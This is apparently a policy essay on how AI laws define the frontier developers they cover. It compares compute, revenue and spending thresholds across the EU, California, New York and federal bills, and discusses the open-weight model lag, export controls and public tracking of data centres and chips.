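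Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A drug maker can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so a regulator can examine one product at a time. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. A rule for individual AI models above a compute threshold could miss several risks. A foreign government might steal the method behind a powerful model, an employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

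They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often. The past two years support this expectation, since new models have appeared every few weeks while the same five firms have stayed in the lead.

A spending test still has to define which spending counts. The sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, human-like abilities, and a company could dispute that it had such an aim. H.R. 9925 instead counts all spending attributable to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whatever the aim. But a company may use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers, so someone has to decide how much of their cost to count.

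Lifland and colleagues explain that only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward SB 27's $1 billion threshold. A company could therefore avoid the bill's requirements by doing more of its research with smaller models. It could do this without giving up much, especially since better algorithms may already let a new model below 10^25 FLOP beat an older one above it. Lifland and colleagues' criticism is more persuasive because they support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models.

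SB 27 is easy to escape partly because it covers only firms that pass both of its tests. Covering firms that pass either test would close that gap but bring in every firm that passes just one. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave both designs open, along with a hybrid in which one large model brings a firm under the law but the duties cover everything risky the firm does. H.R. 9925 is close to this hybrid. Training one model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must have a plan covering security and internal governance across all its frontier models.

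### Six hard cases

Applying each test to these six hypothetical firms shows how the tests differ. Each firm's revenue and spending stay level for three years.

| Firm | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Rich company with an old model | 1.2 × 10^26, in 2025 | $50 billion | $200 million |
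| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26, unreleased | None | $2 billion |
| Small firm with a very large parent | 2 × 10^26 | $5 million; parent $100 billion | $100 million; parent $20 billion |
| Open-weight laboratory | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $400 million |
| Modifier of another firm's model | 2 × 10^25, added to a model of 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $300 million |

The next table shows which tier each firm would fall into, assuming that every firm with a released model offers it in the EU. "Basic" means the lowest tier.

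| Firm | EU | California, New York | H.R. 9925 | SB 27 | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Heavier | Very large | Yes | Yes |
| Old model | Yes | Heavier | Basic | No | No |
| No product | Not before release | Basic | Basic | Yes | Yes |
| Very large parent | Yes | Heavier | Very large | Yes, if the parent's spending counts | No, as written |
| Open-weight | Yes | Basic | Large | No | No |
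| Modifier | No | Probably no | Unclear | No | No |

Every test covers the large laboratory. The company with the old model is the clearest example of a firm that should not be covered but is. California's definition applies to anyone who "has trained" a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company that did so once remains a frontier developer even if it falls far behind. Its revenue, which might come from selling oil or phones, then puts it in the more heavily regulated tier. In the EU, it could try to rebut the presumption. The spending tests handle this case better because they reflect what the company is doing now.

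The laboratory with no product is the most serious omission. It spends $2 billion a year and has trained one of the largest models in the world, but California and New York give it only the lighter duties. So does H.R. 9925, despite its spending test, because a firm must also have more than $50 million in revenue to count as large. That revenue condition does little to protect small businesses, since very few of them spend $1 billion on AI in three years. Dropping it would bring in the laboratory and hardly any other firm. The case is realistic, since the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

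Affiliate rules are meant to cover small firms with very large parents. Without them, a corporation could avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text doesn't mention affiliates, although elsewhere they suggest that a law might treat closely related companies as one. H.R. 9925 covers affiliates but defines them by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting slip. Because these rules depend on control, a large investor with a minority stake would not usually count.

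How the tests should treat the open-weight laboratory depends on how capable its model is. Anyone can download the model, and the laboratory cannot recall it, so a dangerous ability would matter more than in a product the developer can switch off. California's revenue threshold still leaves the laboratory in the lighter tier. H.R. 9925 puts it in the middle tier because $400 million a year comes to $1.2 billion over 36 months. If the model is a year behind the frontier and adds no new danger, the EU and H.R. 9925 requirements are too heavy for a small organisation.

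A training-cost threshold of $100 million gives the same result as 10^26 FLOP in all six cases: at $2 an hour, five of the training runs cost between $167 million and about $700 million, and the modifier's costs $28 million. A good capability test would instead exempt the company with the old model, and would cover the modifier if its additions worked well. A test based on user numbers would tend to cover the old model, which might have millions of customers, but not the unreleased one.

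### Firms that modify another firm's model

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have the most detailed rule for companies that further train a model someone else built. The modifier takes on a provider's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the modifier in the table, that cutoff is 10^26, a third of the original's 3 × 10^26, and the company used only 2 × 10^25. The rule therefore does not cover the company, even though one that trained a new model from scratch with the same compute would be at twice the EU's threshold.

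The answer changes if the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is one-thirtieth of the threshold that would apply if the original developer had disclosed its compute, so the same company with the same model would have a provider's duties. Leading developers increasingly keep this figure secret.

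In California, fine-tuning counts toward a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if the computing it does itself reaches 10^26. H.R. 9925 also adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, but it is less clear about whose computing has to pass the threshold. On a broad reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report on it, but on a narrow one, a company could add a dangerous ability to someone else's model and have no duties under the bill. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company can at least tell whether it is covered when the original developer has published its compute.

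### The dispute over 10^25

The choice of threshold became a public argument in October 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, though he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

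Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks thinks well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

Most of the other criticism came from people who thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would struggle to block a dangerous model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered four criticisms, about overriding state laws, the power to block models,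 how much harm counts as catastrophic, and updates. His statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and attacked in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not address the criticism that the draft would reach too many firms, so Sacks's objection went largely unanswered.

Most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one, so cheaper training alone would not bring "most of Silicon Valley" under the law. The law would also have to treat ordinary fine-tuning as training a frontier model. Many start-ups could soon afford a large training run, though. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and if chips keep improving at the recent rate it will cost about $2 million in five years.

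SB 27 uses the same 10^25 compute threshold but exempts start-ups, because a firm must also meet a threshold of $1 billion in research spending. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a bill that attaches costly duties to 10^25 alone, but much weaker against one that also tests the size of the firm. A low compute threshold is useful in such a bill because it prevents a rich developer from escaping the duties by training more efficiently.

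### Who may change the thresholds

Any fixed threshold will become outdated. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned California's advisers that a threshold may keep covering systems that no longer need attention while distillation and better algorithms produce dangerous models below it. Legislators had left most provisions for updating the threshold out of SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers provide for changing both the threshold's value and what it measures.

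The European Commission has the broadest power to change the thresholds. It can amend them by delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the thresholds.

California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also align the definitions with any that federal law adopts, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. New York's figures are also written into its statute.

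H.R. 9925 would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it would increase 25-fold in the two years that could pass between reviews.

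Spending thresholds also become outdated, even if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that they need updating less often. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 billion every nine days on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers. A threshold of $1 billion a year still distinguishes Anthropic from a start-up, but it now also covers companies that spend a thirtieth as much as the leaders.

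The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which can exclude developers but not add them. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to match today's best models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its model would be above the EU's threshold and below the federal one. The Under Secretary could not lower the federal threshold to cover the model, and the bill would stop states from imposing their own safety reporting or audit duties, so Congress would have to pass another law.

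## Developers outside the thresholds or the jurisdiction

Supervising the largest developers covers the gravest risks only while nobody else can build models with the same dangerous abilities. That stops being true when training becomes cheap enough for firms below the thresholds, or when a developer in another country builds such a model or gives one away.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

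Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer turns money into computing, at a rate that depends on chips, and then turns computing into performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. If i is the money invested,

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both rates improve over time, and this has two effects. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so the developers with the biggest budgets reach new levels first. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading developers had moved on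 to much harder problems.

Suppose AI models gain a dangerous ability at some level of performance. A large investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor may have found a second dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the large investors helps address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

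Some models that need little compute could still be dangerous. AlphaFold, an early protein-structure predictor, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Leading developers can also lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling, because spending more then improves their models little while everyone else catches up.

Supervised developers' lead over others is most useful where a stronger model can defend against a weaker one. A supervised developer could use its best model to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. A regulator who relies on this lead therefore has more reason to worry about biology than about cybersecurity.

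### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose a developer first reaches a given ability with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for that ability then falls by a factor of three each year. After t years the requirement is 10^26 ÷ 3^t FLOP, which is about 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years.

Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that imply a fall of roughly three- to fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might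 Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still, based on the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far.

The estimates differ so much partly because few developers disclose their training compute. A trend line for one level of ability may be based on only a handful of models, and some that Epoch AI has seen imply absurd gains of up to 30,000-fold a year. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, which is one reason Epoch AI's guess is higher.

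The table applies Epoch's best guess, both ends of its range and the threefold example to an ability that first took a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The costs start from $139 million, the price of that run at $2 per H100-hour. Later costs are based on the assumption that chips keep improving by 49% a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
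|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | $16 million | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | $600,000 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4.0 × 10^22 | $25,000 | 7 months |

At the best guess, a well-funded university group could afford the run after two years.

Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured gains depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI describes one comparison in which the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, better algorithms help the richest developers most, which strengthens the performance effect and weakens the access effect. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped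 at 10^18. It also leaves out improvements in data and post-training, which small developers can probably copy more easily than scale.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, no released model met the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order, and neither the White House nor the EU had explained why it chose its number. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Small models also repeatedly outperformed large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

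Comparisons like that one are weaker than they look because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter model if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. Part of the criticism is also out of date, now that several models have passed 10^26 FLOP and the European Commission has specified what to count. Hooker's main objection, that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number, has held up better. Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released, together with an index of several risk measures.

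In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They treat compute as a first filter. The regulator pays attention to a model above the threshold, the developer tests it and assesses its risks, and the results help determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits the first step because it is known before any test results and an outside party, such as a cloud provider, can check it.

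This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since testing can clear them at modest cost, but less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. The regulator then needs another way to bring those models under oversight, such as the Commission's power to designate a model.

Three developments since 2024 make it more likely that a filter will miss something.

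The first is reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because post-training took so little compute at the time. OpenAI later built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but beats it on a range of tests. A regulator can count reinforcement learning towards the total, as the EU does, but two models with the same total may now differ a lot in ability.

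Another problem is that training totals leave out the compute used to run a model, and a model that reasons for longer can solve harder tasks. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that this matters less if dangerous performance takes a great deal of compute, since only large clusters could then supply it.

Developers can also train on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it does little to undermine the claim that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, but it does shorten the time before they appear elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds fine-tuning to these methods, because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training and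 can still change what a model will do.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities without training a model. The years in the table above therefore matter less than how long it takes for an ability to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag has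 averaged four months since January 2026.

The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. If so, the shorter figures understate the lag in ordinary use.

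The lag in cybersecurity is somewhat longer than Raschka's three months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treated the simulated attack as the weaker evidence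 because it had fewer tests of that kind.

In December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, in attacks on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out five months after Mythos 5, so the lag between closed and open models had broadly held. But the models available to anyone had become much more capable, because closed models had made some of their largest jumps in the spring.

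If followers caught up only because training got cheaper, they would probably lag in general ability by more than the measured three or four months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would take about ten months to reach the leader's present level if, for both developers, compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, it would take about seven months. The shorter measured lag suggests that followers have more than a tenth of the leader's training compute, or that they learn from the leaders' models and methods.

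### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. They may have to be quick. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

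Legislation is too slow for this purpose. Under H.R. 9925, a change to a threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication, and by then an open-weight model might match today's closed ones. A regulator could do more with early information. Published lags between closed and open-weight models start from the day the closed model went on sale, but Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. An official who learns of a dangerous ability during internal testing gains those extra weeks or months to warn hospitals or power grid operators.

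This benefit depends on the developer finding the ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may become known only after many people have access to the model.

Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator has few good options. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Supervising everyone with a few chips is harder than supervising five companies. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

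### Laboratories under another government

The developers of the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so an American or European agency can't inspect their offices or order them to delay a release. It also can't assume that they will stay far behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important general benchmarks. Those results don't refute Amodei's estimate, which was about cyber abilities, and the lag AISI measured was only slightly shorter than his range. But a regulator who planned on twelve months would have overestimated the lag.

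China has its own regulations. Belfield counted it in 2024 among the governments that had made frontier AI regulation official policy, and Heim and Koessler report that an early draft of a Chinese AI law used training compute as one sign of a critical system. But a foreign agency has no say in how Chinese officials apply those rules.

A regulator can still learn a lot about models whose developers it doesn't oversee. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without authority over their developers, because anyone can download the weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore be easier for a Western official to examine than an American company's unreleased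 model, though much harder to control.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open ones. Such a framework would also exclude Amazon's Ergo, even though the US government could easily reach Amazon.

### State programmes and models kept inside the firm

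A government may build a frontier model itself. Barnett describes how states that expect a future ban might stockpile chips, or keep them in military data centres that they won't open to inspectors. A civilian regulator at home may have no authority over such a site, and a foreign one has none. Even a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove to a rival that it had none without opening its classified sites. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a state that recruited many of them for a secret project might have trouble hiding their absence from inspectors. Inspectors would lose that advantage if AI systems could do the research.

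When a firm uses a model only internally, the gap in oversight comes more from what the law covers than from where the firm is located. A national regulator has power over a company in its own country whether or not the company sells the model, and a law can impose duties on training, as California's does. The EU's heaviest duties would not have applied to the hypothetical laboratory with no product until it released something. A regulator in a third country has even less power because it cannot block sales of a model that is never sold.

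An unreleased model can do harm in at least two ways. It may speed up the firm's own research and help build a more dangerous successor, which is why Barnett would include such models in any restrictions. Someone may also steal it. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third level, which would probably stop cybercrime groups and insiders. Deleting the model would not fully reassure other governments, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

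### Market access, export controls and agreements

The government of a large market can require foreign developers to follow its rules before they sell there. How well this works depends on how much a developer would lose by staying out. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and some of that comes from customers at home. They would therefore lose far less in sales than the American leaders if they gave up a foreign market. A sales ban also does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

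Export controls limit access to compute. The United States restricted sales of the most powerful training chips to China in October 2022. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how Chinese laboratories scrambled afterwards to build their own language models, an effort that soon centred on open-weight models. According to *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

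The access effect reduces what such limits achieve. If a restriction cut a country's largest training run to a tenth of its former size, and the country could only wait for better algorithms, it would lose 2.1 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and one year if they improved tenfold. Chinese laboratories have a shorter measured lag, of a few months. These figures show that denying chips delays a country for only a limited time. They don't show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories might have had no lag without them.

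Belfield would use chips as an incentive instead. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Domestically, a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The incentive would last only while the importing country could not make comparable chips itself. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, which would bring the largest runs under government security but make governments developers as well as regulators.

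Agreements between states could cover state programmes too, though governments would have to let rivals inspect those programmes. Barnett analyses an arrangement in which states ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development would take nearly as much monitoring as halting it, while a system based on liability or company reports could work with less. Monitoring is much easier to agree on before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run one.

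Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build, while open-weight models lag the frontier by months. Sharing test results is quicker because it requires no inspections or chip limits. In 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes already linked the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and several others. China had committed to setting up its own institute but was not a member.

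## How visible the computing power is

Export controls and inspection agreements work only if governments know where the chips are and who is using them. The claim that a regulator can find the leading developers and their compute depends on the same knowledge. Sastry and colleagues base that claim on four properties of computing hardware.

### The four properties in 2026

Compute is detectable because large sites are hard to hide, and the largest now far exceed the dozens of megawatts that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the IT power capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. This figure covers computing equipment but not cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

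A developer can train a model above a legal threshold at a much smaller site. The 32,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days need about 41 megawatts, and Epoch AI generally leaves out American sites that will not reach roughly 100 megawatts. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period needs about 4 megawatts. Outsiders can therefore find the leaders' sites much more easily than the sites of every developer a threshold covers.

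Compute is excludable because a chip's owner can refuse to let others use it. But to exclude a developer, a government needs the cooperation of everyone who might sell or rent chips to that developer, including foreign manufacturers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to train models on Chinese-made chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

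China's own chips are scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Yet Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If those chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Chinese developers can therefore still reach the threshold, though export controls limit how many such runs they can do.

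Anyone who can count the chips can measure compute, but outsiders have only rougher numbers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that the world total comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates, since companies often don't disclose exact sales. Electrical power is also a poor substitute for a chip count, because the Inner Mongolian site needs about 2.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Tennessee, needs about 0.9.

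The last property is a concentrated supply chain, and it has held up best at the top.

### Counting the firms along the chain

The table counts the main actors at each stage and lists what a regulator could learn from them.

| Stage | Main actors | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 1: ASML | Which factories can make the most advanced chips |
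| Contract fabrication of advanced chips | 2: TSMC and Samsung | How many chips each designer orders |
| AI chip design | 5: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | How many chips of each type, and their first buyers |
| Large data centres | 86 tracked sites | Location, power and often the owner |
| Cloud providers to leading developers | At least 5: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Who rents how many chips, and for how long |
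| Developers with the most compute | 5: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | What the chips are doing |

The tightest bottleneck in chipmaking is the lithography machine, which ASML spent decades and billions of dollars developing. Some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips without it, but considerably less efficiently. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this bottleneck by restricting the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is another bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

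Chip design has become less concentrated. When Nvidia dominated the market in the early 2020s, its sales records covered most of the AI chips a regulator would want to know about. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, an eighth of the world's total for AI chips at the end of 2025.

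Firms at the stages with the fewest firms also know the least about training. ASML's records could help a government estimate how many advanced chips a country will be able to make in three years, but ASML does not know who will train models on them. A cloud provider knows who its customers are, but only the developer knows for certain what a training run is for. A regulator that wants to identify an unknown developer therefore has to work at the later stages of the supply chain, where there are more firms to oversee.

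### How outsiders find a data centre

Epoch AI has shown that a small research group can identify data centres without any legal powers. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a company announcement, news story or social media post. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

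A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but it can be identified by the combination of rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count fans, the researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a data center's cooling capacity indicates how much power its chips can use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and fans, multiplies by the number of units and adjusts for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, implied almost exactly the same figure.

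Local permits can reveal details about a data centre that satellites can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application often lists the number and power of the generators, the address, the owner and any planned buildings. Companies also disclose some facts themselves. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the researchers had six sources for the power of each building. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

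These methods have known weaknesses. The researchers once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Permit rules vary between places, and many foreign authorities publish nothing. Estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

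Public tracking of AI compute has improved quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that Epoch AI was tracking 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide as of November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44%, across 86 sites, for September 2026, and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not deliberately hidden, since it includes many sites under 100 megawatts and the researchers have looked hardest in the United States.

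A government could do better than this by asking grid operators, permit offices and chip sellers for their records. It would also have time to act, since even the fastest large projects take many months to get from empty land to working chips.

### What 946 megawatts can do

Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, which made it the second-largest site by power. Suppose that all of its chips were H100s. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, and each chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then:

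- 946,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.275 ≈ 742,000 H100s
- 742,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^20 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^20) ≈ 337,000 seconds, or 3.9 days

This calculation assumes that the whole site works on one training run, can use all its power and has no breakdowns. It also leaves out the networking equipment that connects the servers. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for this equipment, which would reduce the number of chips to about 650,000 and lengthen the run to 4.4 days.

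Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' peak speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in 2.6 days and complete a training run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about two weeks. Most frontier developers probably use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, so these times would halve if the developer still reached 40% of the higher peak.

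A regulator that learned of a site of this size could be sure that its owner could cross California's threshold, but would have very little time to notice the owner doing so. An inspector who visited monthly could easily miss the whole training run.

### What a satellite can't see

The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same in each case. A developer could train a 10^26 FLOP model over 90 days on about 4% of the chips in the H100 version of Colossus 2 while the rest served customers, and neither satellite images nor electricity readings would reveal the training run.

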